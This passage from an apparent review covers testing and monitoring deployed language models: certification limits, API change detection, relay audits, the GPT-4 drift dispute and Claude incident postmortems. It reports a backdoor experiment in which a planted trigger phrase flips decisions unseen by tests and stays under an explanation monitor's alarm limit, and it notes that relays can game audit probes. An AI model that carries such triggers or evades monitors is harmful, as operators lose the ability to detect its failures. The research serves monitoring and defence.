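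2. Copy the model and change one thing. The original ignores $v$, and the copy gives it a weight $W$, so the copy's score is $s'(x) = s(x) + W\,v(x)$.
3. Run the test. Since $v$ is always 0, the two models produce the same score on every case. They match in accuracy, in calibration and in anything else that a tester can compute from the test inputs, the correct answers and the outputs.
4. Put both models to use, where some cases have $v = 1$. The weight now pushes scores across the threshold and changes decisions. With a suitable weight and enough such cases, the copy's accuracy can fall below the original's by any chosen margin under 50 percentage points.

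In a numerical demonstration, the two models made identical predictions in the test, but in use one was right 82 per cent of the time and the other 41 per cent.

The theorem proves that such pairs are possible, so a perfect match on a test can never rule out a hidden difference of this kind. It does not show how common such models are, and Shakhovska and colleagues state that they do not claim deployed models typically contain such a feature. The theorem also covers only evidence gathered before conditions change. Once gift card refunds start to arrive, checking a sample of live decisions would expose the faulty copy. Adding gift cards to the test would also expose it, but testers would have to anticipate the need for them.

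The researchers conclude that guarding against such failures before deployment requires access to the inside of the model, which customers of a closed model do not have. Their experiments suggest that access may not be enough. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data containing a planted trigger phrase. Adding the phrase to an input could then flip nearly every decision, but neither the test results nor the model's reasons on clean inputs revealed this, because those inputs never contained the phrase. In a similar attack on a Telegram model, accuracy on the researchers' validation data rose from 73 to 89 per cent while the model got 88 per cent of the attacker's messages wrong. Its reasons shifted from 0.10 to 0.18, still within the limit of 0.20, so the envelope as defined would not have raised an alarm. A difference in weights also doesn't show which model is wrong. The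 copy may be the better one if the retailer's policy really does treat gift cards differently.

For live use, Shakhovska and colleagues combined input drift, changes in what the model bases its predictions on, and the model's uncertainty into a single monitor that works without knowing the correct answers. Over the months, the Telegram model's error rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The error of a second model, which predicted the popularity of Reddit posts about climate, rose from 15 per cent in 2019 to 35 per cent in 2023. The monitor's ranking of the periods from best to worst correlated with the true ranking at 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. The Reddit figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to rest on five yearly periods, and a random ranking of five would score at least 0.90 about once in 24 tries.

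The monitor also helped somewhat to decide when the models should abstain. When the models answered only the 70 per cent of inputs that the monitor rated safest, error fell from 29 to 23 per cent on Telegram and from 32 to 27 per cent on Reddit. Someone else would have to decide the remaining 30 per cent.

### What a finite test can certify

The separation theorem depends on a feature that is completely absent from the test. If the test and later use overlap, testers can do much better. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask how many test cases it takes to estimate a model's error rate in each of $m$ known environments to within $\varepsilon$. If the environments have no cases in common, there is no shortcut, and the number grows in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$. If they overlap, a tester can draw all the cases from one mixture $q$ and reweight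 them, counting each case $z$ as $p(z)/q(z)$ cases when estimating the error in environment $p$. The number needed is then of the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that some estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. $V$, here a different quantity from the validity above, measures how far the most distant environment lies from the best available mixture.

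The retailer's two mixes of routine and complex requests, 90 to 10 and 60 to 40, overlap heavily. The best single test for both has 75 per cent routine requests and 25 per cent complex ones. With this test, $V$ for the launch mix is 0.9²/0.75 + 0.1²/0.25 − 1, or 0.12, and the later mix gives the same value. To estimate accuracy at launch, the retailer counts each routine case as 1.2 cases and each complex one as 0.4. For the later mix, the weights are 0.8 and 1.6. One test covers both mixes with little extra testing, provided the retailer included enough complex requests from the start.

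This guarantee holds whatever the model's pattern of errors, but the tester has to know the possible environments in advance. It also doesn't cover furniture requests if the test contains none, because no weighting of the other requests can make up for their absence.

Rules that must hold in every case are much harder to certify. Suppose the retailer wants to know that its assistant never refunds more than the customer paid. Wu and colleagues prove that testing a model from the outside cannot, in general, settle such a claim, because all the failures may sit in one small block of inputs that the test misses. Inputs 40 bits long have about 1.1 trillion possible values, and by their bound even a million queries cannot reliably estimate the number of failures to within 137,000. That many failures would hardly affect average accuracy, but even one would break the retailer's rule. The result is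 a worst case over a broad class of possible models, and knowing more about how a model works can make the problem easier. A simpler solution is for the retailer to have ordinary software check the amount before any money leaves the account.

### Assistants with no listable domain

These methods all assume that someone can describe the cases a system will face. Users can ask a general-purpose assistant for almost anything, and an assistant with tools finds some inputs itself by searching files and websites. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues argue that agents undermine the usual method of sorting cases into classes and testing one from each. In one of their scenarios, a military planning agent proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force is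 committed. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might try the harmless one and assume the other is covered.

They propose specifying a role instead of everything the agent might do. A commander would trust an agent only for a stated job, such as advising or planning, in a stated context. Testers would sample cases from within that role and context and claim nothing beyond them. The idea comes from the operational design domain, and they name two obstacles to applying it here. Military operations are harder to list in advance than roads and weather, and an enemy will try to create the conditions that the list leaves out. The second obstacle is worse because cases outside the list will not arise by chance. The proposal is also untested, since the review drew on published documents and interviews, not on trials with agents.

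When an agent's role is bounded, a monitor can at least track which tools it calls, which sources it reads and which actions it attempts. Richard and colleagues also suggest checking high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind built for search-and-rescue drones. When a drone photographs a clue, such as a pair of broken glasses, language models assess whether it belongs to the missing person and propose where to search next. A separate program estimates how likely the person is to be there, given the terrain and the time elapsed, and another calculates how much time and power the search would use. Plans that fail these checks go to a human. A conventional safety limit, such as a boundary on where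 the drone may fly, would not stop a safe flight to the wrong search area.

The retailer could limit even a very general assistant to reading the order, questioning the customer and issuing a refund up to the purchase price. Any attempt to do something else would count as leaving the role, and staff could see it at once. But wrongly refusing a refund is within the role, so the retailer would still need to test how well the assistant decides.

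## How can a user tell that the system itself has changed?

Limiting an assistant's role and the cases it handles is of little use if the model behind it changes. Most organisations that use a language model do not hold a copy of it. Their software sends each request through an application programming interface (API) to an *endpoint*, an address where a provider serves a named model. The retailer chooses a model by name and writes the prompt, and the provider controls the rest.

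A provider can change a model in many ways without changing its name. It can retrain the model, which alters the *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can store the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. It can also edit a hidden system prompt or a safety filter, route some requests to another model, or move everything to new chips and serving software. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) points out that Google announced this in a changelog, but the model's responses gave no sign of it.

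Model names that include a date are supposed to refer to one fixed version, but that version's output can also change. OpenAI's documentation says the company's infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Facchini had one dated version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. The prompts were identical in September 2025 and September 2026. Over the year, the model's preference for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Across the study's nine effects combined, a difference this large between the two dates would arise by chance about once in 200 tries. However, no single effect passed the strictest test, and the 2025 responses did not record which model had produced them. A third run five weeks after the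 second gave much the same results, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the change.

Users can rarely tell from documentation whether a system has changed. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one in its published evaluations. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs them. Another, Replicate, identifies every deployment by a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that they are still using the same version. With other providers, customers have to infer changes from the outputs.

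### Comparing two sets of outputs

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it usually picks each one at random from a set of likely candidates. Two different replies to the same prompt are therefore no evidence of a change. A user has to compare distributions. The null hypothesis is that today's outputs come from the same distribution as the reference outputs:

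$$H_0:\; P_{\text{now}}(\hat y \mid x) = P_{\text{ref}}(\hat y \mid x) \quad \text{for every probe } x.$$

The probes are a fixed set of prompts. The natural time for an operator to collect the reference outputs is the day of the competence evaluation, because the aim is to tell whether the system has changed since it passed.

Suppose the retailer sends one short prompt many times and records the first token of each reply.

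| First token | Reference | Today |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 60% | 50% |
| "Hi" | 30% | 35% |
| "Dear" | 10% | 15% |

A common measure of the gap is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2, or 0.10. Whether chance could plausibly explain a gap of this size depends on the number of replies. If the percentages come from 100 replies on each date, the expected counts under a single shared distribution are 55, 32.5 and 12.5 on each date. Pearson's chi-squared statistic is the sum of the squared deviations from these counts, each divided by the expected count, and here it is 2.3. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large 32 per cent of the time. With 1,000 replies on each date and the same percentages, the statistic is 22.9 and the probability falls to about 1 in 100,000. At these percentages, the retailer would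 need roughly 260 replies from each date to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Earlier methods of detecting a change needed a lot of text. Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) applies a two-sample test to whole passages of output. Other researchers re-ran benchmarks, as in a well-known 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The method proposed in that paper tracks log probabilities and requests only a single token of output.

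### Tracking log probabilities

Some providers return the most likely candidates along with the chosen token, usually between 5 and 20 of them, with the natural logarithm of each one's probability. One request then gives the retailer most of a distribution that it would otherwise have to estimate from hundreds of replies. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches with other customers' traffic and on varying hardware, so Chauvin and colleagues compare averages.

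They send the letter "x", request one token, and repeat this $N$ times for each of two periods. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ tokens appear in all, the test statistic is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

When a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. To judge whether $D$ is large, the method pools all the responses, splits them at random into two equal groups, recalculates $D$, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a $D$ at least as large as the original. In the retailer's example, the three log probabilities differ by 0.18, 0.15 and 0.41, so $D$ is about 0.25. If the values normally fluctuate by only 0.02, almost no random split will produce a $D$ that large, and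 a couple of dozen responses from each date are plenty.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. They then scored each method by how often its test statistic was larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one, with 0.5 being chance. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92, a quiz of 100 algebra questions 0.88 and Model Equality Testing 0.67. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas Model Equality Testing did so only when half the weights were deleted. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the quiz. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the sensitivity figures may not carry over exactly to the largest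 commercial systems.

For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the p-value with a stricter alarm rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $D$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the average of its 100 recent values. At a $D$ of 1.0, a typical listed token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The retailer's $D$ of 0.25 would not raise an alarm under this rule, however small the p-value.

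Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints of 7 providers, roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year per endpoint, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A host can still change the precision or software it uses to run these models.

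These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. In June and July 2025, the researchers had asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The absence of alarms at OpenAI is compatible with Facchini's result. The periods only partly overlap, and the alarm rule ignores small shifts. The rule also compares each day with the day before, so a provider that moved traffic to a new model over several weeks might never cause a daily change large enough to trigger an alarm. An operator avoids this problem by comparing each day with a fixed reference from the day of the competence evaluation.

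The main restriction is access. Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities on request. In September 2025 OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks of those models impossible there.

### Probes that sit on a border

An overlapping team, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), describes a method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that needs only the returned text, not log probabilities. The method is sensitive to changes because it finds and uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice.

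Inputs that leave two tokens tied as the most likely next token can reveal even a small update to a model. The model gives every token a score $z$ and picks it with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose an update raises one of the tied scores by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 51.2 per cent, which would take thousands of replies to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3 per cent, so a handful of replies is enough to reveal the change.

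The general result says how much evidence one reply carries about a small change. With only two candidate tokens, it reduces to

$$R = \frac{p(1-p)\,g^2}{T^2},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first token and $g$ is how far the update moves the gap between the two scores. At an exact tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter however low the temperature, so $R$ grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. If one token leads, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and $R$ falls to zero. Low temperature therefore makes a border input extremely informative and an ordinary prompt nearly useless.

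A user can find border inputs without any knowledge of the model. Chauvin and colleagues send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and fluctuations on the server make them common in practice. The researchers found at least one border input at 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. They then sample each chosen input 50 times as a reference. Later checks use five inputs, with three replies each.

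With only three replies per input, two equally likely tokens will give three identical replies a quarter of the time, even when nothing has changed. A rule that raised an alarm whenever a known token was missing from the replies to even one of the five inputs would go off in about three quarters of checks on an unchanged model. The researchers therefore average the total variation distance across the inputs. In live monitoring, they reported a change only when this average had stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

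On a similar set of altered models, this method scored 0.90 and would cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The nearest text-only competitor scored 0.88 and would cost $67. The method still scored 0.87 when a model had been fine-tuned for only a single step. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found persistent changes at eight of them. That is a higher rate than in the log-probability study, but the endpoints and alarm rules differed. Together AI's changelog confirms one of the eight changes, a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

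*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which costs more per check. It sends 800 short requests, converts the replies into vectors that represent their content, and measures the distance between the new set and the reference set. It uses the same prompts for every model, so nobody has to find new ones after each change. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, it flagged an endpoint run by the host Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

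### Checking access bought from a reseller

Many customers reach models through *relays*, services that resell access to several providers' models. A relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that substitution was widespread among the unofficial services it audited, and *KBF* (2026) flagged 7 of 28 relay endpoints as inconsistent with the model they advertised. These tests compare two sellers, the relay and the official API, with the official API as the reference.

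The test in Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, exploits the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, each model has its own favourites. The auditor puts five such questions to the official endpoint 1,000 times each and stores the counts, then puts them to the relay 50 times each, for 250 requests in all. Each question gets its own chi-squared test, like the one in the greeting example, and the five p-values $p_j$ are combined through

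$$A = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12 - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan A.$$

The tangent is very large for tiny p-values and zero at 0.5, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, and the auditor rejects the claim that the endpoints behave alike.

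Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5 per cent of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The method can also estimate what share of requests a relay diverts to a cheaper model, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. In simulations where the relay diverted half of the requests, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points.

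A failed audit is still weak evidence of fraud. The researchers also had the test endpoint serve the advertised model with altered settings. The audits often rejected GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models after some minor alterations, a category that includes neutral system prompts and shorter output limits. They never detected some larger alterations to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash. A customer who gets a rejection should therefore ask the relay about its settings before accusing it of substitution.

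A dishonest relay can also recognise the probes and send only those to the genuine model. Mixing probes into ordinary traffic and changing them often would make this harder. Tests can also miss a reduction in reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before it answers. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) finds that earlier auditing methods cannot check it. Miao and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, so a relay that reduced reasoning effort on real requests could pass their test.

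### What an alarm leaves open

These tests detect behavioural drift, which may or may not come with a loss of competence. At one endpoint in the log-probability study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Parasail moved to other machines, and Together AI replaced a model with one twice its size. The tests flagged all three changes, but a model's reply to the letter "x" doesn't show whether a retailer's refund decisions improved, worsened or stayed the same.

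Greater sensitivity does not help with this, because with enough replies a test can reject the null hypothesis after almost any change of hardware. Leshin and colleagues monitored several hosts of the model Kimi K2 in November 2025. Nearly every check at one host, DeepInfra, detected a change, while none did at the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot. A retailer using DeepInfra that repeated its competence evaluation after every alarm would have been testing almost constantly.

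A lack of alerts from the monitor is also only limited evidence that nothing has changed. The cheapest tests examine only the first token, so they can miss a setting that makes long answers end early. They also cannot detect environment shift, because the probes stay the same regardless of what customers ask or what the refund policy is. The retailer's unannounced cut in the return period, for example, would not change any reply to "x".

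## Does a change in behaviour mean a loss of competence?

Behavioural drift and lost competence can each occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations. The refund desk could show all four at different times.

| | Competence kept | Competence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour unchanged | An ordinary week with the same model, the same kinds of request and the same policy | The retailer cuts the return period without telling the assistant, which goes on approving day-45 returns |
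| Behaviour changed | A new model writes longer replies but makes the same decisions | A new model refuses valid claims for damaged goods, and approvals fall |

Whether behaviour counts as unchanged depends on how closely the operator looks. Suppose that in every 1,000 requests, an update makes the assistant wrongly refuse 20 that it used to approve and wrongly approve 20 that it used to refuse. A dashboard that tracks only the approval rate shows no change, but accuracy falls from 95.2 to 91.2 per cent.

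*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines more visible changes that updates caused in essay-grading models. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the severity of the grades shifted by 45 points, and agreement with human graders rose. Between 4.5 and 4.6, severity shifted by 133 points in the other direction, and agreement fell. An alarm on severity could have gone off after both updates, even though the first improved agreement with human graders.

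### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

A well-known argument about this began in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task consisted of 500 questions such as "Is 17077 prime?", with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four, because the June version mostly skipped the reasoning and gave only an answer. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had become worse, and the paper seemed to confirm this.

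Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could therefore get full marks by always answering "prime" and no marks by always answering "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They left out numbers with factors below 30 so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched the other way, from "composite" to "prime". Even when the March GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it typically listed the possible divisors and said that none worked, without dividing by any of them. By this account, none of the four models could test for primes, and each update had replaced one default guess with another.

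The effect of such a swap on the score depends on how many of the test numbers are prime. If half are prime, always answering "prime" and always answering "composite" both score 50 per cent. Among the whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, the range used in the test, about 11 per cent are prime. On a random sample from that range, always answering "prime" would score about 11 per cent and always answering "composite" about 89 per cent, so the change in GPT-4 would have looked like a large improvement.

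Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *capability*, what a model can do, from *behaviour*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, affects which capabilities the model displays. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect behaviour to vary a lot between versions of a model and capability to vary little, and they found nothing in the paper to suggest otherwise.

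A later version of Chen and colleagues' paper includes a task where the change is harder to explain as a switch from one guess to another. The models had to count "happy numbers". A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 was right 83.6 per cent of the time in March and 35.2 per cent in June. Without that instruction, it scored 27.0 per cent in March and 32.0 per cent in June. The drop therefore appeared only with the instruction, which helped GPT-4 much less in June. The June version may have lost the ability to work through such problems, or it may have kept the ability but needed a different prompt to use it.

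For an operator with a fixed prompt, a change in behaviour can have the same result as a loss of capability. A competence evaluation tests the model together with its prompt, so it measures something closer to behaviour than to capability in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A system can therefore lose competence while the underlying model keeps all its capabilities. The distinction is still useful for repairs, because a new prompt may restore competence if the model still has the capability.

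Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They acknowledge that users spend a lot of effort finding prompts and routines that work, and that a change in behaviour can break them. It is "little comfort" to a frustrated user, they write, that the capability still exists. They also warn that software built on a model may stop working when the model's behaviour changes.

In the same study's code generation test, LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, accepted 52 per cent of GPT-4's replies in March and 10 per cent in June. The June version had begun to add formatting marks around its code, which made the replies invalid as programs. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and found that the share of accepted programs had risen from 52 to 70 per cent.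 The update would therefore have caused serious failures in software that ran the replies directly, but improved results for software that removed the marks first.

Newer models have similar problems. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrapped its output in extra data structures and that Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. Such lapses may barely affect an overall correctness score, though each could break a program that relies on the old format.

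### How an average hid a fault in Claude

The opposite mistake is to treat a steady test score as evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the infrastructure serving its Claude models in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8 per cent, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting. This occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so a reply to an English question might contain Thai characters. In the third, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler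 bug that could drop the most likely token. This happened only under certain conditions on the server, so a prompt could fail once and work the next time.

Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the misrouted replies were. Suppose the model succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks on a normal server and 60 per cent on a wrongly configured one. With 0.8 per cent of traffic misrouted, the overall success rate is

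$$0.992 \times 90 + 0.008 \times 60 = 89.76 \text{ per cent},$$

a loss of about a quarter of a percentage point. Even if every misrouted request failed, the rate would fall only to 89.28 per cent. Both losses are smaller than the variation between runs that Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured, so one ordinary test would not reveal either. With 16 per cent misrouted, the rate is 85.2 per cent. That is a serious loss for customers, but even then a single low score could be chance.

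The average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm fell. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that if one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. If 1,000 users send 50 requests each and the fault strikes 0.8 per cent of requests at random, about 330 users have at least one bad request, and most of those have only one. If routing is completely sticky, eight users have 50 bad requests each and the other 992 have none. Those eight would be right to say that the model had become much worse, even though it hadn't for anyone else. In the actual incident, about 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted, and some had many more.

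Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks failed. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which keeps the overall task score high. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, so user reports seemed to contradict one another. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing those systems is essential for catching routing errors, because a test on a correctly configured server would keep scoring 90 per cent however many customers' requests went elsewhere.

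### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a second episode, in March and April 2026, to a setting, a fault in how the product handled memory, and a line in the system prompt. The API was unaffected, so the API change tests described earlier would have found nothing.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. The company judged the loss of intelligence acceptable, but users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

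Anthropic's tests missed the second change. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. They fixed it on 10 April.

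The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The drop is evidence that the original set of evaluations was too narrow. The instruction can't explain the complaints from March, which came before it.

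Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will also add waiting periods for changes that might reduce quality, and release those changes gradually. More of its staff will use the same version of the program as customers, since many had been using a version for testing new features.

### An audit by a user

Before Anthropic published its explanation, users tried to measure the decline themselves. The most detailed attempt, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April 2026. Claude wrote it from the developer Ben Vanik's logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo, who published it on GitHub.

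The audit does not count correct and incorrect edits, so it measures working habits. One such habit is reading a file before changing it, as a careful programmer does, and the logs record both actions.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
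| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

This is strong evidence of behavioural drift. It also suggests a loss of competence, since an agent that edits a file it hasn't read is more likely to break something, and users usually interrupt an agent because they think it is making a mistake. But the user's work changed too, and it isn't possible to tell from the logs how much of the drift came from that and how much from a change in Claude. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In March, the user moved up to five to ten or more sessions at a time across ten projects, and recorded API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. About a quarter of the March requests came from sub-agents, which do research for other agents, so an agent may sometimes have edited a file that another had read.

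The baseline is also weak. Judging from the percentages, there were about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the third. Files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 5.2 in the week of 9 February, before the supposed decline began. Re-running a fixed set of old tasks with the same files and instructions would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

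Anthropic confirmed the main complaint, that Claude Code had become worse for some users, but its report doesn't mention the audit. Of the three changes it describes, only the lower default effort was in place during the audit's third period. The reasoning bug began three days after that period ended, and the brevity instruction came two weeks after the last log. None of the three can explain the decline in February.

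In a reply to the audit, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, offered a possible explanation for its estimate that reasoning had become 67 per cent shorter by late February. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. Cherny wrote that this and the lower default effort would have affected the estimate. Anthropic's later report does not list adaptive thinking as a fault. Cherny also rejected the claim that quality fell because Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users, saying that hiding it changed only the display. The audit also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy times, but the company says it never intentionally degrades its models. InfoQ concludes that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes but that the company's account does not verify every claim in the audit.

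### Counting the requests that changed

An operator comparing two versions of a system can learn more from individual requests than from averages. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple drift statistic for versions $t$ and $t+1$:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome of request $x$ under version $t$, such as answering it, declining to answer or passing it to a person, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of requests. In practice, the operator runs both versions on a fixed test set and calculates the share of requests with different outcomes. If the retailer's new assistant produces a different outcome for 30 of 1,000 old requests, $D$ is 3 per cent.

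The link to competence becomes clear if one divides the changed requests into three groups. Let $a$ be the share that went from right to wrong, $b$ the share that went from wrong to right, and $c$ the share that went from one wrong outcome to another. Then

$$D = a + b + c, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = b - a.$$

If the correct answers have stayed the same, accuracy on the test set can't rise or fall by more than $D$. The retailer's 30 changed decisions could take accuracy from 95.2 per cent to as low as 92.2 or as high as 98.2. Accuracy could also stay the same, with 15 new errors and 15 corrections. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed language models kept a similar accuracy while many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

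The 2023 study also included an American medical licensing exam. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent between March and June, but Chen and colleagues found that 12.2 per cent of its answers had changed. The formulas imply that between 4.2 and 8.2 per cent of all answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0 per cent went from wrong to right. The share of new errors may therefore have been nearly twice the 4.2-point drop in the score.

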